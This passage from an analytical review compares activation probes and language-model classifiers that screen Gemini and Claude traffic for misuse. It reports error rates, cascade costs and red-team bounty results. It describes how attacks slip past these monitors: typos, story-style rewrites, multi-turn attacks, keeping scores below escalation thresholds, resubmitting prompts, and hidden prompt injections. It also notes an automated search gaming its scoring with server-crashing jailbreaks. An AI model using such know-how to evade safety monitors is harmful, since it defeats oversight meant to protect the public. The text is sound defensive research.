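Messy text can also weaken probes that take a maximum. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) put a typo in every second word of their test prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate for malicious prompts fell by about 3.8 percentage points for the attention and MultiMax probes, and by 6.85 points for a linear probe that used only the last token.

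### What training on long prompts costs

A developer could instead keep the plain attention probe and train it on long prompts. This works well, as the bottom row of the table above shows, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations take up so much memory. Gemini's width isn't public, but at the width of Gemma 3 27B and two bytes per number, one layer produces nearly 11 gigabytes of activations for a million-token prompt. The full training set no longer fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to write special software to move the data in and out in pieces.

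The extra cost matters more during development, when researchers try many designs and train each one repeatedly, than for a final version. A single probe is cheap to train, and a company that runs Gemini could presumably afford to spend 22 times as much on the final one. During development, Kramár and colleagues trained every probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on validation data.

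### One score from nine error rates

To set thresholds and rank the classifiers, the researchers combine the error rates into one number. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 2 for false positives on security questions and conversations, and 5 for missed attacks. Their formula seems to weight every test set separately, but the published totals only come out if one first averages the rates within each of these three groups:

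$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

Here $F$ is an average false positive rate and $M$ is the average share of attacks missed.

One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful requests in a million, one percent of the harmless requests is about 10,000 false flags, and ten percent of the harmful ones is 10 missed attacks. The weights therefore count one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false flags. That may be reasonable if a flag only triggers a further check, but many developers would want a different ratio if it blocks the user.

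A classifier can also have a low weighted error and still miss most attacks. One that never flags anything has no false positives and misses every attack, so its weighted error is only $5/57$, or 8.8%. The moving-average probe's error was 8.63%, which makes it barely more useful than no monitor under these weights. The 20-head MultiMax probe, at 38.14%, was far worse than no monitor. The mean linear probe had an error of 6.18%, even though it missed nearly every long attack.

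### The probe against three language models

The table splits each classifier's weighted error into its three parts. The parts don't always add up exactly because the published error rates are rounded.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Security prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.01 | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 2.21% |
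| Selected probe | 0.85 | 0.32 | 1.45 | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2.57 | 3.71% |

Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than the selected probe, which contradicts parts of the paper. In a figure caption, the paper states that the improved probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It also states in the text that one version of the rolling-window probe, which replaces the window average with MultiMax when the probe is in use, beats all the language models. That version's weighted error is 2.50%, lower than the selected probe's but higher than those of Flash and Pro.

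The claims may date from an earlier version of the metric, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. By that measure, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. But the probe missed 69.61% of the red-team prompts at the threshold those weights produced. The researchers changed the weight because the miss rates were so high. Which classifier is best therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false flag.

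The prompted models are also at a disadvantage under any such metric. The researchers adjusted the probes' thresholds to suit the weights, but they couldn't do this for the prompted models, which return a verdict with no score. One could get a score from a language model's output probabilities, as McKenzie and colleagues did with Llama.

None of these differences is certain. The selected probe flagged about ten of the 812 harmless long prompts, while Flash flagged six. Because false positives on ordinary prompts are weighted heavily, that difference of about four prompts accounts for more than a third of the gap between 2.04% and 2.64%. The published error bars are wide, and most overlap. The bars for probes show how much the result would vary with another 100 training runs, whereas those for language models show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

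The same caution applies to comparisons among the best probes. When the researchers simulated repeatedly training 100 probes and keeping one, the selected probe beat its MultiMax variant 48% of the time. They could establish that the selected probe is better than the mean linear, moving-average and plain attention probes trained on short prompts. Changing the design lowered the error much more than choosing the best of 100 training runs, which usually lowered it by about 0.3 points. The typical error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.7% for the selected one.

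### Where each one is better

Flash and the selected probe have rather different strengths.

| Test set | Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Security conversations | 19.67% | 11.48% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
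| Long attacks | 6.06% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 13.51% | 26.25% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 8.74% | 2.41% |
| Red-team prompts | 20.65% | 42.46% |

Some of these sets are small. The percentages are consistent with about 231 long attacks, of which Flash missed 14 and the probe missed 7, so the probe's advantage there could partly be due to chance. The red-team result is more solid, with the probe missing 183 of 431 and Flash missing 89.

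The probe probably leads on existing jailbreaks and does poorly on red-team prompts because it relies on finding a passage that resembles its training examples. Many known jailbreaks add text around a harmful request but leave its wording recognizable, so a rolling window can find it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the request into part of a story, there may be no such passage, but a language model can still follow the story and work out what the user wants.

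On multi-turn attacks, the lack of training data may be to blame. The probe saw 41 of them in training, and the harmful intent may not be visible in any single window of ten tokens. More examples could fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. (The activations in a window do carry information from earlier turns, so a small window doesn't make the task impossible.)

The red-team prompts aren't aimed at the weaknesses of a particular classifier. The researchers first built an attack in which a language model could revise its prompt over ten turns and was told after each one whether it had worked. Ten independent first attempts succeeded more often, so they used only the single-attempt version. To check that the rewriting hadn't made a request harmless, another model compared the answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave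 to the original.

If a rewritten prompt gets through 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of at least one success. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

### Trusting the probe at the extremes

The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so a developer can benefit from using both in the two-threshold cascade described earlier. The probe classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below $\tau_1$ and as harmful if it is at or above $\tau_2$. Flash classifies the prompts with scores in between.

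To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system in which Flash decides every case and sort the prompts by probe score. They then let the probe take over prompts from the two ends of the list. Each step saves a call to Flash and changes the weighted error, so the procedure takes the calls that add the least error first. Let $L(k)$ be the change in error from calling the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts harmless, and $R(k)$ the change from calling the $k$ highest-scoring ones harmful. If the probe takes $k_L$ prompts at the bottom and $k_R$ at the top, then

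$$\text{change in error} = L(k_L) + R(k_R), \qquad \text{calls saved} = k_L + k_R$$

The change can be negative where the probe corrects Flash's mistakes, so the cascade can perform better than Flash alone. Some of Anthropic's cascades also performed better than their second stage alone.

The error was lowest when Flash classified about 8% of the cases. Sending it more prompts raised the error. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left Pro's reasoning tokens out of its cost. They chose the best operating point using the test data, so the result is slightly optimistic, and the error bars overlap here too.

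Kramár and colleagues put the cost of such a cascade at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt, but they don't show the calculation. If the 8% of prompts sent to Flash were of average length, the cost would be about a twelfth, which is still a large saving. (An appendix sometimes gives the share as 3%, which would mean about one thirty-third.) A fiftieth is possible if the cascade mostly escalates short prompts, because one prompt of 900,000 tokens takes more computation than hundreds of short ones.

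It is less clear how well the cascade handles the attacks the probe is worst at detecting. A red-team prompt that scores just below the probe's ordinary threshold goes to Flash, which catches most of these prompts, but one that scores below $\tau_1$ is not sent to Flash. The researchers report the cascade's result only as one weighted error, so the share of red-team prompts in each group is unknown.

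They also considered randomizing between two pairs of thresholds, which lets a developer meet an exact budget. Attackers could exploit this by resubmitting the same prompt until it got the lenient pair. The lowest-error cascade doesn't need randomization.

### Automated search and deployment

The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from a plain attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and found some similar to MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt. Its weighted error was 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe. The scores that guided the search included results on long prompts, which gave the design some advantage.

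Such a search can exploit flaws in its scoring. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve their red-team attacks, it sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't say which design Google chose, how often the probes flag a prompt or what happens when they do.

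## Anthropic's 2026 production system: a probe backed by a separate classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Sharma et al., ICLR 2026) describes most of the design of Anthropic's system, whereas Google hasn't published the design of the comparable probes it runs on Gemini's traffic. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe on the main model's activations scores every exchange, and a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the ones with high scores. The probe replaced the small language model that was the first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade and accounted for 77% of that cascade's cost.

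### Labels for whole exchanges, scores for single tokens

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini score only the prompt, which is complete before scoring starts. Anthropic's probe also scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, so it must produce a usable score after every token. But each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful label doesn't show where the harm begins.

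Suppose two exchanges open with the same 100 tokens about how a pesticide affects insects. The first continues with 20 tokens on turning the pesticide into a weapon, the second with 20 tokens on storing it safely. The simplest way to train a probe is to copy the label of the exchange onto each of its tokens, so that every opening token counts as harmful in the first exchange and harmless in the second. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the activations in the two openings are identical, and the probe has to give both copies of a token the same probability of harm, $p$. Its loss on the pair is

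$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The probe therefore learns to give a 50% probability of harm to text with nothing harmful in it.

Sharma and colleagues made two changes to the training. Write $z_t$ for the probe's logit at token $t$. They first average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Averaging over a window limits the effect of a single stray token, as in the probe selected for Gemini. The loss excludes the first 15 tokens of an exchange, which don't yet have a full window.

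The other change is to the weight of each token in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t \ge 16} c_t\, \ell(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)), \qquad c_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{u \ge 16} e^{\bar{z}_u}}$$

$y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln \sigma(\bar{z}_t)$ for a harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-\sigma(\bar{z}_t))$ for a harmless one. The weights $c_t$ sum to 1 and grow exponentially with the smoothed logit, so the tokens with the highest smoothed logits determine most of the loss.

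The table shows the effect on the pesticide example. It treats the logits as already smoothed and counts all 120 tokens.

| Exchange and smoothed logits | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: opening at −4, weapon instructions at +4 | 3.35 | 0.025 |
| Harmless: every token at −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Harmless: one token at +4, the rest at −4 | 0.051 | 3.86 |

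The scores in the first row are what a developer would want, but equal weights give them a high loss because the label makes the harmless opening count as 100 mistakes. Softmax weights give the opening less than 0.2% of the total weight, so the loss is close to zero. In the third row, softmax weights turn the trivial loss from a single false spike in a harmless exchange into a large one. That suits a system in which one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

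McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe uses the same kind of weights to combine the logits of a finished text into one score. The Anthropic probe uses the weights only in training, to combine losses, so each token's score can be used on its own in deployment.

In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits. The researchers never tried training with the moving average, but the mismatch between training and use is small, since both methods average over recent tokens.

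### Training on every layer

The main model in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4, and the probe uses the activations of all its layers, joined into one vector. The researchers labeled the probe's training data with probabilities from a separate classifier, which they had fine-tuned from the same model. The plain harmful-or-harmless labels of the synthetic data worked about as well, so a developer doesn't need such a large classifier to train a probe. Using more than about a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe.

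Activations from every layer take up a lot of memory, the same problem that made training on long prompts so resource-intensive for Kramár and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them. The main model's forward pass then accounted for nearly all the computation, and the researchers could train several versions of the probe on the same recomputed activations.

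### The probe against two separate classifiers

The comparison uses the two language models from the earlier cascade: the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 and an internal model about a third its size. All three classifiers process whole exchanges, and the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

The attacks are roughly 7,000 human red-teaming exchanges on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. None of the people who wrote them had contributed to the classifiers' training data. A grading model confirmed that the answers contained harmful detail, and further filters removed refusals.

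The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, or roughly 100 exchanges. It did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as Haiku 4.5. Probes did less well in Anthropic's 2025 study, where the best ones detected less than a separate model that used 9% of the main model's computation. The two results don't conflict, because the 2025 probes used only one layer and scored only prompts.

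All three miss rates may be underestimates. The researchers count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags the exchange at any point, even after most of the harmful answer has appeared. The attacks are also a fixed set, and none of their writers were trying to get past this probe.

In ablations, which remove or change parts of the design, a probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The best window was about 16 tokens, and much shorter or much longer ones did worse. Using fewer layers also raised the miss rate. An all-layer probe takes so little computation that the extra layers are worth using, provided the serving software can output their activations.

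The researchers also tried the training method from Anthropic's first output classifier, which gradually replaces each token's score with the highest score so far. The smoothed softmax loss worked better for the probe.

### False flags on harmless science

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many more, but the difference limits the comparison considerably. They set the three thresholds to flag WildChat conversations at the same rate, and few of those conversations are about science. If they had used scientific requests instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have missed more attacks, perhaps more than the smaller language model.

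He et al., two of whom were the first authors on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reproduced the design of Anthropic's probe on open-weight models. They measured how well the probe separates one set of chemical-weapons attacks from several sets of harmless text. The figures below are log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows their revised design, which averages the eight highest-scoring windows and penalizes uneven scores on harmless examples.

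| Harmless test set | Anthropic's design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions (MMLU) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| WildChat, not about chemistry | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| WildChat, about chemistry | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The harmful examples are the same in every row, so the differences come from the harmless text. Ordinary chats about chemistry are much harder to tell apart from the harmful examples than chats about other subjects, which fits what Sharma and colleagues observed. The probe separates the exam questions almost perfectly even though they are full of chemical vocabulary, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The chats may be harder partly because, unlike exam questions, users' questions about chemistry have the same form as the attacks.

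He and colleagues also compared their revised probe with separate classifiers, made by fine-tuning a full copy of each main model. On Llama, the probe scored 82.2% on biology and the classifier scored 82.4%. The probe was about ten points ahead on chemistry, while the classifier led by 7.5 points on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. A separate classifier of that size doubles the computation, so a tie is a good result for the probe. However, the classifiers might have done better with more training, since they had only one pass through the training data and the probes had up to 20.

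The same experiments include a version of the rolling-window attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini. On chemistry, Anthropic's design did better on all three main models, with 78.9% on Llama compared with 70.1% for the Gemini design. On one of the two biology tests, the Gemini design did better on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Neither design is clearly better. The texts average about 3,000 tokens, so they don't test the very long prompts the Gemini design was built for.

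Another result suggests that such probes can be improved with little extra compute. Each layer of a language model has an attention step and an MLP step, and each adds its output to the token's vector. Probes usually use the running total, but He et al. got better results with the outputs of just one kind of step, taken from every layer. On chemistry, using the MLP outputs raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points, depending on the model. The best choice differed between biology and chemistry, so a developer would have to test it for each subject.

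### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Sharma and colleagues next averaged the logits of pairs of classifiers. Combining the two separate models gave a modest improvement over Haiku 4.5 alone. Combining the probe with Haiku 4.5 gave a much larger improvement and let through fewer attacks than any other pair or any single classifier.

Averaging the two scores helps more when they are less correlated. If both scores have the same variance across the attacks and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is $(1+\rho)/2$ times that of either one. Suppose each classifier alone misses 1.4% of attacks and the scores follow a normal distribution. At the same threshold, the average misses 1.2% of attacks if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.55% if it is 0.5.

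The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two classifiers rank the same exchanges. On the red-team exchanges, the correlation was lower between the probe and Haiku 4.5 than between the two separate models. The more likely explanation is that the probe responds to different features of an exchange. More random noise in the probe's scores could also lower the correlation, but it would have raised the probe's miss rate too, and the probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller language model. The separate models probably have similar weaknesses because the researchers made both by fine-tuning small language models on the same data. The probe had the same kind of training data but relies on a different network.

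The researchers chose each ensemble's weights using the test data, which makes the results slightly optimistic. This probably matters little, because each pair has only one weight to choose, the test set has thousands of exchanges, and weighting the probe and Haiku equally did nearly as well. Every pair also had the same advantage, so the choice of weights can't easily explain why the ensemble with the probe did best.

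An ensemble on all traffic would still require running Haiku 4.5 on every exchange, so the researchers tested a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and Haiku processes only those whose score crosses a threshold. The system averages the two logits for those exchanges and uses the probe's score alone for the rest. On the test data, the cascade blocked more attacks than Haiku did on its own, with a hundredth of the computation.

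### The deployed cascade

The production system has the same structure, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main model. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In an ordinary cascade, the first stage's score has no effect after it escalates an exchange. In Anthropic's system, it still has more than half the weight in the final score. If the probe's logit for an exchange is +2 and Haiku's is −3, the final score is −0.25. If the probe's logit is +4 instead, the final score is +0.85, so a system with a threshold of 0 would flag the exchange despite Haiku's low score. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues had suggested keeping the first stage's score this way.

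The arrangement benefits from the two classifiers making different mistakes. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science also affects the final verdict, although Haiku can correct some of those errors. An attacker can get through by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold, as in any cascade, or by triggering escalation but keeping the weighted score low enough.

Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, recording the verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Haiku therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

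### Four different savings

The published savings range from 8-fold to 100-fold because each one uses a different baseline. Take the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on one exchange as the unit. The earlier cascade had a first stage that cost a third of this and escalated 10% of traffic, while the probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5%:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10}{0 + 0.055} = \frac{0.433}{0.055} \approx 7.9$$

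This matches the eightfold saving that Sharma and colleagues report. Most of it comes from removing the first language model, which saves 0.333 units, while the lower escalation rate saves 0.045.

The 100-fold saving is relative to running Haiku on every exchange. Since Haiku accounts for nearly all of the cascade's cost, the probe must have escalated about 1% of exchanges in that experiment. At the production rate of 5.5%, the same comparison gives a saving of $1/0.055$, or about 18-fold. The researchers don't explain why the probe escalates more in production. Real traffic may contain more requests that look suspicious, or the researchers may have lowered the threshold to guard against attacks that the test data doesn't include.

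| Saving | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 100-fold | Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange, test data |
| 18-fold (calculated) | The same, at the production escalation rate |
| 8-fold | The earlier cascade of two language models |
| 40-fold | The single exchange classifier, built from Haiku 3.5 |

The 40-fold figure also includes the gains from newer models and better serving software, which have nothing to do with the probe.

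These numbers help explain a discrepancy in the earlier cascade's cost. If the old two-filter system costs 100, the reported costs of the two cascades are 27.8 and 3.5. Dividing these by 0.433 and 0.055 respectively gives a cost of about 64 in both cases for running the updated Haiku classifier on all traffic. The threefold saving that the researchers report for that classifier would put it at 50. The two cascade costs are consistent with each other, so the threefold figure is probably the one that was rounded or measured differently, unless the researchers derived one cascade's cost from the other's.

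Anthropic puts the system's overhead relative to the main model at roughly 1%. A simple check, taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead, gives 0.83%. The 23.7% comes from older classifiers and a different main model, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

Anthropic's 1% overhead figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, but the system guards Sonnet 4.5. With 5.5% of exchanges escalated, a 1% overhead means the Haiku classifier needs about 18% as much computation per exchange as Opus 4. If Sonnet 4.5 needed half as much computation as Opus 4, the overhead would be about 2%, still far below 23.7%.

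### Is the new system harder to break?

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which worked on more than five but not all of the eight target questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four they tested.

The table compares the four. The researchers give no error bars for the vulnerability rates, so the 95% intervals here are calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

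| System | Main model | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0.036% |
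| Probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap, and the last contains all of the one above it. If the production system were as easy to break as the earlier cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the red-teamers would find one or none nearly half the time. The data therefore don't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. They also don't rule out that it made the system less robust, because the top of the production system's interval is about three times the earlier cascade's rate. Even if the production system were as easy to break as the two-filter system, a result this favorable would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

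The discovery times are also inconclusive. The production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which the researchers describe as the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the minimum of five or thirteen discovery times is likely to be much shorter than a single discovery time. The earlier cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the one in the production system.

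The four systems also guarded three different main models, and a newer model may refuse more attacks by itself. The comparison between the last two systems is the fairest available because both were tested under the revised bounty program, but it is based on small counts, with only one vulnerability against five.

The case for the production system is that it needs less computation. The researchers replaced a language model with a probe, which cut computation by a factor of eight, and saw no sign of lower robustness when people were paid to attack the new system. This is considerably better evidence for using a probe as a first stage than the 2025 study provided, because nobody had attacked the probes in that study.

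Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool than separate classifiers, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The bounty program doesn't test this claim, because participants attacked the combined system. He and colleagues also used fixed collections of attacks, and they say their tests don't cover an attacker who knows about the probe and tries to weaken its signal.

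### Refusals

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first Constitutional Classifiers, which refused an extra 0.38%. The newer version of the two-filter system is a fairer baseline. Its rate was 0.073%, so the drop from it is about a third.

The production system would refuse about 500 requests per million, more than either of the two systems immediately before it. The single exchange classifier refused 380 per million and the earlier cascade 360. The probe's weakness on harmless science could be responsible, but the measurements also differ. The production figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, while the other two come from each system's first week in service. All three rates include correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused is somewhat lower.

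A developer's rules for a classifier can affect refusals far more than the choice between these designs. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged the model capable of giving serious help with biological weapons. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Opus 5 answered it. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt more harmless uses and retrained the classifier on new data. This reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests, a much larger change than the difference between 0.036% and 0.050%.

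### Tests and changes since

The robustness figures all come from Anthropic's own bounty program. US and British government testers found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of the company's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The system has probably changed as well. Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that it has repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust and to reduce costs, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. By then it was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people took part in an average month.

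In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the month of the shadow deployment. The gap covered 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

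## How probes fare on data they were not trained on

Users send prompts that differ in subject, wording and format from the ones a probe was trained on. Most of the probes described so far performed reasonably well on new material, apart from the failures on very long inputs in the Gemini study. Their developers had chosen the training data carefully, for example by including harmless text on the same subjects as the harmful text. With less careful training data, a probe can score nearly 100% on prompts like those it was trained on and still miss every harmful prompt in a new collection.

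### Probes that learn the look of a dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes used the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Half of the training data was harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and the other half was harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of dangerous questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same collections.

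The researchers then tested the probes on three datasets the probes had not been trained on. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful requests caught, while Dolly contains only harmless requests. The table shows five of the fourteen probes.

| Main model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
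| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The probe in the bottom row did best on the two harmful collections, but it still missed more than half of each. Using a larger main model didn't help, since the probe on the 70B Llama caught less than half as much as the one on the 8B Llama. Changing the layer made little difference.

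The likely cause is that the harmful and harmless training prompts come from different collections. Any difference between the collections, such as a habit of phrasing, also predicts the label, and training doesn't penalize a probe for using it. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. As in the high-stakes study, the probes could therefore have scored well by relying on vocabulary alone.

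A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless questions in a different style, the probe classified 96% of them correctly. The probe was evidently responding to the phrasing of harmful prompts. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

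Any classifier trained on the same data would probably make some of these mistakes, because the altered prompts are near copies of the harmful training examples. A fine-tuned language model might flag many of them too. Wang and colleagues didn't fine-tune one for comparison, so their results can't show that probes are more prone to this mistake than separate classifiers.

When asked directly whether each prompt was harmful, three of the main models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. They could therefore recognize harm in plainly worded requests that probes on their own activations missed. The information was somewhere in the network, but the probes hadn't learned to find it at the last token of an ordinary prompt.

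### Holding out whole datasets

Training on a single harmful collection is an extreme case, and a developer would normally combine many. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material such as an email or document so that a model processing it will follow them. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor, as do the researchers who ran the two studies of appended instructions discussed below.

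The usual way to test a classifier on such a mixture is cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Each of the 18 datasets then appears in both the training and the test data. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which removes one entire dataset $D_i$ from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, trains a probe $f$ on everything else, and tests it on what was removed:

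$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

The tester repeats this for every dataset, so every test prompt comes from a source that the probe has never seen.

One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from Enron, the former energy company. In ordinary testing, a probe can learn to classify text formatted like an Enron email as harmless, and it will be right every time. Similar shortcuts are available for much of the data, because six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. When the Enron emails were held out of training, the probe had to classify them using what it had learned from the other datasets, and the share it wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

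| Main model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the loss at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded values in the last row differ by slightly more. The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 for the probe on Llama means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, it ranked 88 in the wrong order instead of 4, or 22 times as many.

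Detection rates also vary widely between datasets, so a developer can't predict from the average alone how a probe will do on a particular new kind of prompt. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on agents (models that use tools), but only 42.8% of HarmBench. A probe on Qwen3.5 2B caught none of those attacks on agents.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole loss. Fomin showed that a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time, so a probe could certainly learn such shortcuts. But removing the 14 most clearly dataset-specific features he identified changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because the classifier fell back on other features that carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those features cause the loss. He also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less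 dependent on their training sources, and none came close to eliminating the loss. Datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless can't fully explain it either, because the probe still lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on five datasets with a mixture of both.

### Guard models on the same prompts

Fomin also ran three text classifiers on the benchmark. PromptGuard 2, a small model from Meta, checks for attacks on a model's instructions, and Llama Guard checks for harmful content. The third is Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as a judge. The table compares them with a probe on the same Llama model. The probe was always tested on datasets missing from its training data, and its results use the stricter of the two thresholds Fomin reports.

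| | Llama Guard | PromptGuard 2 | Prompted Llama | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Hidden injections caught | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attacks on agents caught | – | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

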